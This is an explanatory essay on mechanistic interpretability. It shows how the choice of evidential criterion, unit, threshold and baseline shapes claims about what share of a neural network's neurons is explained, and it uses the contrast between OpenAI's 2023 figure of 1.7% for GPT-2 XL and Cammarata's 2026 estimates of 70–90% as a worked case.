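# How the standard of evidence determines how much of a neural network counts as explained

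## What is being claimed when a share of a model is said to be explained?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the parts of a neural network do and how they jointly produce its behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Because no blueprint exists for the trained network, researchers work backwards from the finished model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

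A scope claim states how much of a model's components or behaviour someone has explained. Researchers often express it as a share, such as the percentage of neurons that have an explanation or the fraction of a behaviour that a few components account for. The claim always depends on an evidential criterion, which is the test, including its threshold, that an explanation must pass to count as a success. A percentage quoted without its criterion is close to meaningless, because researchers can change it substantially by choosing a different test or threshold, without learning anything new about the model.

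### The parts of a language model

Most of this research now concerns language models built on the transformer design. Such a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Between input and output sits a stack of layers, each with two kinds of machinery. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another: in "Anna dropped the cup because she was tired", a head might bring information about "Anna" forward to "she". MLP blocks, also known as feed-forward blocks, then work on each position separately. The standard block takes the list of numbers h at a position and computes

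W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where training has fixed W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry alone. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) belongs to one neuron, and the value of that entry on a given token is the neuron's activation. In the original transformer σ turned negative values into zero. The gated blocks of newer models such as Llama 3 let an activation take either sign, so an analyst can count the positive and the negative side as two units, each of them a neuron pole.

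The simplest neuron to explain is one that responds to a single thing. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Manipulating it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) imagine one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and no single label would fit it.

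For this reason, many researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's activations that they take to represent one concept each. A feature might be 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, features don't match single neurons because networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. For example, the activations of two neurons define a plane, which can hold three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at full strength, the other two each register −0.5. These false readings cause little error as long as the three concepts rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a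 hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. For instance, in a small model, one attention head can pass information about each token to the next position, and a second head can use that information to predict that C comes next in the sequence A B C A B.

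Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by ablation, which means replacing the part's output with zero, an average, or its value from another input, and seeing what changes. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the third option with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If values copied from the Italian prompt change the answer from Paris to Rome, the copied parts carry information about which country is in question. The experiment doesn't show which parts carry information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. The effect of an ablation is M(model as it is) − M(model with the part replaced), where M is whatever score the researcher cares about. Often M is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 1.39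 if it gives it one quarter.

### Ten neurons and three true percentages

A hypothetical model has ten neurons and performs five tasks, A to E. An analyst describes each neuron and scores the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on fresh text, where 1 is perfect prediction. She then sets each neuron to zero in turn and records the rise in loss. Finally, she works out which neurons each task depends on.

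| Neuron | Description score | Rise in loss when set to zero | Tasks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | A |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | A |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.04 | A, B |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.05 | B |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.07 | C |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.09 | D, E |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.10 | B |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.15 | C |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.20 | D |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | E |

Six neurons clear her pass mark of 0.7, so she has explained 60% of the neurons. The rises in loss add up to 1.00, and these six neurons contribute 0.30, so she has explained 30% of the neurons' effect on the output. She can follow only task A from input to output, because each of the other tasks passes through at least one neuron without a good description, so she has explained 20% of the tasks. All three figures are true of the same work, and she could use any of them in a paper's title.

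(The 30% rests on an assumption that often fails, namely that effects add up. If neurons 5 and 6 can stand in for each other, removing both may raise the loss by far more than 0.16. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) treats this kind of interaction as a question to settle by experiment for any group of neurons.)

The 60% is component coverage, the share of the parts that have a passing description, and the 20% is behaviour coverage, the share of what the model does that the descriptions account for. Weighting the parts by their effect, as in the 30% figure, brings component coverage closer to behaviour coverage without making them the same measure. The two can change independently. If the analyst had described only neurons 1, 2 and 3, her unweighted component coverage would have been 30% instead of 60%, but her behaviour coverage would still have been 20%.

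Behaviour coverage can also be high when understanding is low. Barez and colleagues define one version of it as the fraction of a behaviour's prompts on which replacing the chosen components changes the score by at least some minimum, τ. Suppose the analyst replaces neurons 1 to 3 on 100 prompts for task A, and the probability of the right answer changes by at least ten percentage points on 80 prompts and by at least one point on 97. Coverage is 80% if τ is ten points and 97% if τ is one point. It measures whether she has found the components that matter, which is a real achievement, but she could get either figure without knowing what those components do.

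### What goes into the count

A claim that some share of a model has been explained involves seven choices, each of which can change the reported share: the unit, the total, any weighting, the inputs, the test, the pass threshold and the baseline.

Researchers do not agree on which unit to count. They have studied the same kinds of behaviour at the level of whole attention and MLP modules, learned features and single neurons. Many turned to features because of polysemantic neurons, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons do as well on sparsity, the property that made features attractive. Researchers also define "neuron" differently. Mueller and colleagues use it for any single entry of an activation vector, including the outputs of attention blocks, while the narrower sense covers only the hidden units of MLP blocks.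 In the invented model, suppose every neuron takes both positive and negative values and the analyst's six good descriptions cover only the positive side. If the two sides of each neuron are counted separately, she has explained six of twenty, or 30%.

The total is easier to overlook because a percentage doesn't show it. If the analyst discards neurons 9 and 10 before counting because she found their descriptions too vague to use, she reports six of eight, or 75%. If the model also has five attention heads that she never examined, and she counts them along with all ten neurons, she reports six of fifteen components, or 40%. Both totals are defensible. The first gives her success rate on the neurons she considered usable, while the second is more informative about the model.

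People disagree about how to weight neurons because they have different purposes. Weighting neurons by their effect is appropriate for measuring how much of the model's ordinary performance the descriptions cover. But a neuron that matters in one sentence out of a million has almost no effect on the average loss, even though it may be the only neuron of interest to someone looking for a rare or hidden function. Counting neurons equally at least gives that neuron the same weight as the others.

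Every score in the table also depends on the text used to measure it. A description that predicts a neuron's activations well on newspaper articles may fail on computer code, and a neuron that seems inactive on articles may activate often on code. Behaviours also depend on the choice of text, because in practice researchers define them by a set of prompts. "The model's arithmetic" therefore means its arithmetic on those prompts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, add that the text used for scoring should not overlap with the text used for writing the descriptions. Otherwise a description can score well by fitting accidental features of the examples it was based on.

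### What counts as an explanation

The choice of test matters most because it determines what "explained" means in the claim. An analyst might label a neuron "the word blue". The easiest evidence to gather for that label is the set of passages that activate the neuron most strongly. If the top twenty all contain "blue", the label fits the neuron's strongest activations, but those passages don't show what the neuron does at moderate strength, when it might also respond to "green" or "Tuesday". Sharkey and colleagues also warn that this method often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions.

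Predicting new activations is harder. The analyst uses the label to forecast the neuron's value on each token of text she has not looked at, with a high value on every "blue" and a value near zero on the rest. Success depends on where the neuron stays quiet as well as on where it fires, provided that the scoring rule counts both, which some rules do not. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the first three. The right description is "pet". One rule, recall, measures the share of the pictures that set off the neuron that also fit the description, so "animal" gets full marks, as "pet" does. Precision measures the share of the pictures fitting the description that set off the neuron, so "dog" gets full marks too. A third rule takes the number of pictures that both fit the description and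 set off the neuron, and divides it by the number that do at least one of the two. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5, so it is the only one of the three rules that singles out the right description.

Even a perfect forecast of a neuron's activations covers only what switches the neuron on, not what it does to the rest of the model. To learn about its effects, the analyst has to change something. Given the prompt "She painted the door blue. The door is now", she might predict that setting the neuron to zero will make "blue" a less likely next word and leave the answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. That prediction can fail even if the neuron's label has forecast every activation correctly. Later layers may not use the neuron, or it may make "whale" and "cheese" more likely, because those words tend to follow "blue". The scores in the ten-neuron table are for forecasts of activations,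 so from her six successes the analyst knows when those neurons fire. The loss column shows that the neurons also have some effect downstream, but she has no description of that effect.

The pass threshold turns a range of scores into a yes or a no, which discards much of the detail. At 0.7, the analyst's three figures were 60%, 30% and 20%. At 0.5, neurons 7 and 8 also pass, tasks B and C become traceable, and the figures are 80%, 55% and 60%. At 0.9, only neurons 1 and 2 pass, no task is fully traceable, and the figures are 20%, 5% and 0%. Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding, which is a good reason to publish all the scores alongside the headline figures.

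The last choice is the baseline, the reference case to which a score is compared. If a description scores 0.7, but the analyst's ten descriptions still average 0.6 when she shuffles them and scores each against the wrong neuron, most of that 0.7 reflects the scoring method. For effects, the baseline can be a random set of components. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the ablation of a chosen set with the ablation of random sets of the same size. In the invented model, six neurons drawn at random would carry 0.60 of the total effect on average. The six described neurons carry 0.30, so the analyst has explained the less influential part of the network, which is not clear from either "60% of neurons" or "30% of the effect" alone.

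Ablation also has a baseline, which is the value that replaces the original activation. Suppose neuron 10 has an activation near 4 on almost every token, and later layers depend on that constant. Setting the neuron to zero raises the loss by 0.25, while setting it to its average of 4 raises the loss by only 0.01. If the other nine neurons give the same results under both methods, switching from zero to the average reduces the total effect from 1.00 to 0.76. The six described neurons then account for 0.30 out of 0.76, or 39%, instead of 30%, even though their descriptions haven't changed.

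## Why did one count find 1.7% of neurons explained and a later one 70% to 90%?

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a real counterpart to the ten-neuron model. In 2023 an OpenAI team found good descriptions for about 1.7% of its neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started that project and had since joined the AI startup Goodfire, concluded that about 70% of the neurons in the same model have one main meaning. He put the share at roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model. GPT-2 XL had not changed between the two counts, so the difference in its figures must come from how the researchers counted.

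### How OpenAI scored its descriptions in 2023

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work of explaining neurons, which researchers had until then done by hand. They asked GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored its answers. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, but its 307,200 neurons are far too many for anyone to examine one at a time.

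Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 read those passages, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description such as "color-related words". Then a separate run of GPT-4, the simulator, received the description and some text but no activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score compares the simulated values s with the true activations a:

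r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²)

where a bar marks an average. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and it is close to 0 when the two are unrelated. Its square is the share of the variation in activations that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.7 means about half.

Bills and colleagues also devised a more demanding score based on ablation. They replaced the neuron's real activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They divided that change by the change from replacing the real activations with their average, then subtracted the result from 1. If the simulated activations change the probabilities by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.10, the description scores 0.8. This takes a lot of computing, so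 the team mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was writing descriptions that helped the simulator but meant little to people.

Scores depended heavily on the choice of text. Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random passages may contain hardly any activity to predict, and scores on random text were generally low. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes this mixture as ten excerpts per neuron, five containing its top activations and five chosen at random. The descriptions were also based on text where the neuron fired most strongly, so half of the test used the same kind of text.

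Huang and colleagues show that such a test can miss errors in a description that is too broad. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" while its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong. But the five top excerpts contain "2000" and need not contain "2001", so the test may catch the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description gets a perfect score.

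The number of neurons that passed depends on the pass mark. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. At that score, a description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, as measured using GPT-4. Huang and colleagues put the number scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the neurons. The 1,700 is easy to confuse with the 1.7%. According to Atkinson and Feucht, roughly 98.5% of neurons score below 0.718, so the 1.7%, or about 5,200 neurons, corresponds to a pass mark of about 0.7 on the mixed excerpts.

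A neuron could also score below 0.7 for reasons that have little to do with the neuron itself. GPT-4 might have missed a pattern that a person would spot, or the simulator might have misapplied a good description. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did and that scores rose with the ability of the explaining model. It also said that some neurons may be too complex for any short description. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons for which GPT-4 both found a short description and predicted activations from it well enough to score at least 0.7, and a better analyst might explain more.

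One result from the same project suggests that scores depend heavily on the unit being explained. In layer 10, the average neuron scored only 0.147. The team then searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. They wrote a description for a random direction, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated. The resulting directions averaged 0.718. This comparison favors the directions, because the search selected them for their scores, but the explainer and the test were the same in both cases.

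### What "one main job" means

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 15 October 2026) argues that researchers can read a network's neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata describes the 1.7% as the 2023 project's most generous measure. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B do one main job, although many of these also have minor responses to related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a companion paper. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary.

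A pole can respond to several things and still count as having one job, if its weaker responses are related to the main one. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, and a Trump neuron that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. His three categories add up to about 100%, so there is no category for a pole that responds to two unrelated things. Such a pole would presumably be counted among those not yet understood.

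Automated tools did at least part of the judging. In one case Cammarata describes, a tool reported that the Titanic neuron had additional, unrelated jobs. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was the next word, which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says that nearly all apparent failures turn out to be tool errors like this one when his team examines them closely. But re-examining failures can only raise the share of neurons that pass. Finding out whether the tools also pass neurons that should fail would require re-examining the successes just as carefully.

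Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on several choices, above all how far down an analyst goes into a neuron's weak activations. Suppose a neuron peaks at 10 and, in a million tokens of text, rises above 5 on only 200 of them. An analyst who examines everything above half the peak reads 200 contexts. If she examines the top 0.1% of tokens instead, she reads 1,000 contexts, 800 of them with weak activations, and will probably list more things the neuron responds to. Looking only at strong activations in the sets he has studied more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, although he notes that the samples are small.

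The two counts also use different units. Qwen3-32B has gated blocks, and the text that drives a neuron positive may have little to do with the text that drives it negative, so it is reasonable to describe each pole separately. The 90% is therefore a share of poles, not of neurons. A neuron that goes positive on cooking and negative on tax law counts as two poles with one topic each, but if whole neurons are counted, it is polysemantic. Even setting polysemanticity aside, if one pole in ten fails, anywhere from 10% to 20% of neurons may have a failed pole. Counting poles instead of neurons matters much less in GPT-2 XL, because its activation function lets almost nothing negative through (the lowest possible value is about −0.17).

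In Cammarata's account, a process he calls recursive generalization connects the offshoots. During training, a neuron grows like a branch and sprouts sub-branches in nearby directions. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it detected two unrelated things. The idea goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons grow over training.

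The rival explanation is superposition. If that is right, many different groupings would work almost equally well for a network, so an analyst learns almost nothing from finding that two things share a neuron. If neurons instead grow by generalizing, a shared neuron is evidence that the network treated the two things as similar.

Under superposition, a network short of neurons should mix more unrelated things in each one, whereas under recursive generalization its neurons should just become coarser. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the neurons were coarser in smaller models. Where a large model has neurons for many specific kinds of car, a small one has a single neuron for all of them. This is better evidence for his view than the 90% is, because it concerns why things share a neuron. But it comes from image models, and someone still has to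 judge whether a given grouping is coarse or arbitrary.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented it as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard illustration of how networks mix unrelated concepts.

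Cammarata now thinks they misread it. When he looked again for what the images had in common, he saw a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

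These further cases matter more than the ingenuity of the reinterpretation, because a good redescription should correctly predict responses that the old one got wrong. An analyst using the label "cats and cars" would not expect the neuron to respond to a pool table, but one using "V shapes" would, and the neuron does respond. The new label also explains why some animal faces don't activate it.

On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify, according to HeadTopics, that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share. This makes the neuron harder to classify. If a plain V on a white background activates it as much as a cat's face does, "V shapes" fully describes its input. If cats and cars activate it considerably more than other pointed objects do, "V shapes" is only part of the description, and an analyst who used it to predict activations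 would be somewhat wrong. The phrase "one main job" covers both cases, but under the 2023 scoring method one could pass and the other fail.

Cammarata also attributes some of the old pessimism to InceptionV1 itself. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged. A model's design can therefore substantially affect how easy it is to interpret, and part of the gap between an old figure and a new one may reflect differences between the models. The GPT-2 XL recount is valuable because it rules out that explanation.

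### Two counts of the same model

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in the recount Cammarata, using modern AI tools, estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The margin of sampling error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about four percentage points either way. If the true share were 1.7%, a sample of 500 would contain about eight or nine such neurons, but Cammarata counted about 350.

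The increase must therefore come from better descriptions, a different criterion, or a change of unit, which is the least likely of the three for the reason given above. Lowering the old pass mark can't by itself account for the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. If no neuron scored below zero, a pass mark that 70% of them cleared could be no higher than 0.147 / 0.7 = 0.21. A description with that score accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations, which is too little to count as an explanation. So either the descriptions got much better or Cammarata used a different kind of criterion.

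Either change could be enough. Suppose an analyst tests a simplified Titanic neuron on ten tokens. The neuron's activations are 10, 9 and 8 on three tokens that refer to the Titanic. They are 7, 7, 6 and 6 on four tokens that come just before the word "boat", and zero on the last three. Given the description "the Titanic", a simulator predicts a high value on the first three tokens and zero on the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.66, so the neuron doesn't count as explained if the threshold is 0.7.

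The neuron can pass if only the description changes. With "the Titanic, or the point just before the word 'boat'", the simulator predicts a high value on all seven active tokens, and the correlation rises to 0.95, so the neuron comfortably passes the old test. It can also pass with the poor description if only the criterion changes. An analyst who asks whether the neuron's strongest activations share a theme sees the Titanic at the 10, the 9 and the 8, and records that the neuron has one main job. Either change turns a failure into a pass, but only the better description helps the analyst predict more accurately when the neuron will fire.

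To measure how much each change contributed, researchers could take the same 500 neurons and put each neuron's 2023 description and a new one through both tests.

| | 2023 test: simulated activations correlate with real ones at about 0.7 or more | 2026 test: the description names one main meaning behind the strong activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's descriptions from 2023 | 1.7% | ? |
| Descriptions from 2026 tools | ? | about 70% |

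If the old descriptions did nearly as well as the new ones under the 2026 test, most of the increase would be due to the change in test. If the new descriptions passed the 2023 test for most neurons, the tools would have improved a lot, and the criticism that Cammarata used a more lenient standard would be much weaker. Both of these untested combinations might also score low, which would mean that reaching 70% requires both better descriptions and a more lenient test.

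Half of the material for this comparison has been available since 2023, when OpenAI published its descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with the scoring code. The comparison needs the same simulator throughout, because a more capable one would probably raise the scores of the old descriptions too. We can't infer the values in the two empty cells from the published 1.7% and 70%.

Better tools probably account for a good part of the increase. In 2023 GPT-4 worked from 20 passages per neuron, and some patterns can't be seen from those alone. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led back to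 "pr" as well. An analyst who never decoded the addresses could not have seen this.

An older result, which Cammarata cites, also counts against the idea that the criterion explains the whole difference between the counts. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The rubric did not require a correlation of 0.7, and most neurons still looked unreadable to the rater. This evidence is weak, because a one-layer model may have messier neurons than GPT-2 XL, and a rater in 2023 did not have the tools of 2026.

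The 20-point gap between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B is harder to interpret. Cammarata thinks larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. But the 2023 team found that scores dropped sharply as the model under study got bigger, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Both could be right if neurons in large models respond to specific but subtle things that GPT-4 could not name at the time. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the self-satisfaction of someone whose bargain purchase has outperformed the expensive alternative. A model given 20 passages about vacuum cleaners and headphones could easily label that neuron "product reviews". The two percentages also use different units, so the 20-point gap does not measure how much cleaner the newer model is.

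### Is "one meaning" too loose?

The reception was divided. Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic moment, while interpretability researchers tended to be more reserved. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In his view Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. (Nanda also doubts that partial readings of neurons can guarantee a complete picture of what a model is doing, which is a separate question.)

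Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter, considers the essay a solid contribution but overstated in some ways. He points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. He is right about the two most quoted figures, which differ in model, unit, tools and criterion. The GPT-2 XL recount resolves the part of the objection about the model, but not the part about the criterion, which is Nanda's complaint.

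The 2023 paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that GPT-4's descriptions were overly broad. A broad description is hard to disprove if the only evidence is a list of inputs that activate the neuron. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, "animal" fits every picture that activates a pet neuron, and the mistake shows only when the neuron is tested on pictures of bears and monkeys, which don't activate it. "V shapes" runs the same risk, since the neuron may ignore most V shapes. The description of the bargain-hunter's self-satisfaction runs much less risk because it is so specific that an analyst could refute it with a few well-chosen sentences.

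Recursive generalization can also connect unrelated things, because each step only has to be related to the one before it. "Iy" is related to "diy", and "diy" to "do it yourself". Equally sensible steps could lead to home improvement, then mortgages, then interest rates. Anyone would call a neuron that fired on both "iy" and interest rates polysemantic, even if Cammarata's growth story correctly explained how it came about. To call the neuron clean, he would need to limit how far an offshoot can stray from the main job, and the limit he chose would affect the percentage.

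Cammarata concedes much of this in the essay. He writes that the exact share depends on what one counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. He doesn't think that choice matters much for interpretability. He would have preferred to give no single score, and kept one only because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He thinks the important question is why things share a neuron, and he regards a neuron with two or three meanings that the network treats as similar as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He also suggests that calling a neuron polysemantic often means that the observer has not yet found the explanation.

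This is a reasonable defence of the research program, because neurons that looked like nonsense have more than once turned out to make sense, and it would be a mistake to stop looking. It is a much weaker defence of the 90% figure. If an apparent mixture always means that the observer should try harder, no neuron can ever be confirmed as a mixture, and the share of neurons counted as clean can only rise as observers get better at inventing explanations. Modern language models are very good at this, and will suggest a connection even between interest rates and do-it-yourself.

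There is a fairly simple way to measure how much this matters. Take the strong activations of two neurons picked at random, mix them together, and present the mixture to the judge as if it came from a single neuron. The judge ought to reject it. Let f be the share of these artificial mixtures in which the judge nevertheless finds one main meaning, and let t be the true share of one-meaning neurons. If the judge accepts every genuine case, and is fooled by real mixtures as often as by artificial ones, the share that passes is

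p = t + (1 − t)f, so that t = (p − f) / (1 − f)

If f is 2%, the figure for GPT-2 XL falls only from 70% to 69%. If f is 40%, it falls to 50%, and the figure for Qwen3-32B falls from 90% to 83%.

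## How do the neuron figures change when descriptions must pass predictive and causal tests?

Cammarata's percentages depend on judging whether a neuron's strong activations belong together. An analyst can do this without predicting how the neuron will respond to new text or what the model would do without it. Two earlier papers had shown that a plausible description can fail badly at both kinds of prediction.

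### Two early warnings

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave a large set of sentences to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer, and these suggested a meaning for the neuron. When they repeated the experiment on the same model with a different set of sentences, the top sentences suggested another meaning. The top sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of books, suggested a third.

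Neuron 221 was not unusual. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, where a pattern is any property that a set of sentences shares. If they had found exactly one pattern in each dataset, the count would have ranged from 1, for a neuron with the same pattern in all four, to 4, for a neuron with a different pattern in each.

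The illusion arises because a neuron's strongest activations are only the strongest in the text at hand. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 9 on recipes, 6 on weather reports, 5 on song lyrics and less on everything else. In a dataset without recipes, weather reports activate it most, and in a dataset with neither, song lyrics do. An analyst would write three labels, each accurate for one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that track a concept across all text from those that do so only within one dataset or one small region of the activation space. Their result shows that an analyst who has looked at one dataset can't tell which kind she has found. It doesn't show that BERT's activations are meaningless, since BERT does have some directions that track a concept across all text.

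Huang and colleagues put the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL in 2023 through a predictive test and a causal one. They took the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had scored as best explained and used each description to predict which strings would activate its neuron. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. For a neuron with exactly those scores, if 100 strings fit the description, the neuron activates on 64 of them and on 64 others that don't fit. Dividing the 64 matches by the 164 strings that fit the description, activate the neuron or do both gives 0.39. This is the same rule that singled out "pet" in the example of the six pictures.

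These were the 2023 project's best results. A test that penalised every false positive and false negative would probably have failed many of the neurons that passed, bringing the project's figure below 1.7%.

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues asked whether a neuron carries the concept in its description to the model's output. Suppose a neuron is described as tracking the year. An experimenter runs the prompt "The year after 2000 is", but replaces the neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about 2001. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should shift from 2001 towards 2002. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons causally mediated the concepts in their descriptions. This doesn't prove that the neurons have no effect, because if ten neurons carry the year together, changing one may not change the answer.

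### How many neurons does a model need at once?

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The paper lists three results that would have shown neurons to be a hopeless unit of analysis. Neurons might rarely have had an identifiable role, they might have taken extreme values on inputs that no short description could cover, or their descriptions might have been too vague to predict when they fire. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, so it is not an independent check of his essay, but it replaces a general impression of neatness with experiments that could have counted against neurons.

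The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in this kind of model contains many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

The sparsity test measures how much the model relies on its weak activations. For each token, in each layer, the experimenters kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and set the others to zero. They left the shared expert untouched. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

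This bears on how far down to go into a neuron's weak activations, the choice that Cammarata thought affected his percentage most. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Analysts therefore have a better reason than convenience to ignore the middle, since the model makes little use of it. But this holds only on average, because zeroing 92.2% of these activations could disable a rare function while hardly changing the mean loss.

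The 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert, whose neurons the experimenters all kept. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) recalculated the figure with the shared expert included and got about 18% of the active neurons. A shared expert of 512 neurons per layer would give this figure, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that it could also drop weak neurons in the shared expert, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. For the same rise in loss, the model therefore needs 7.8%, 12% or 18% of its active neurons, depending on which neurons are counted and how the experimenter selects them.

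The study by inneratom-ai mainly tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. It covers 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense, meaning that every neuron processes every token. For each model, inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep to stay within that limit. The study is self-published on the forum LessWrong and unreviewed, so its numbers may be less reliable than their precision suggests.

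In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, roughly twentyfold. Both are true because the number is the share multiplied by the total, and the total grows 36-fold:

0.379 × 37,000 ≈ 14,000

0.215 × 1,330,000 ≈ 286,000

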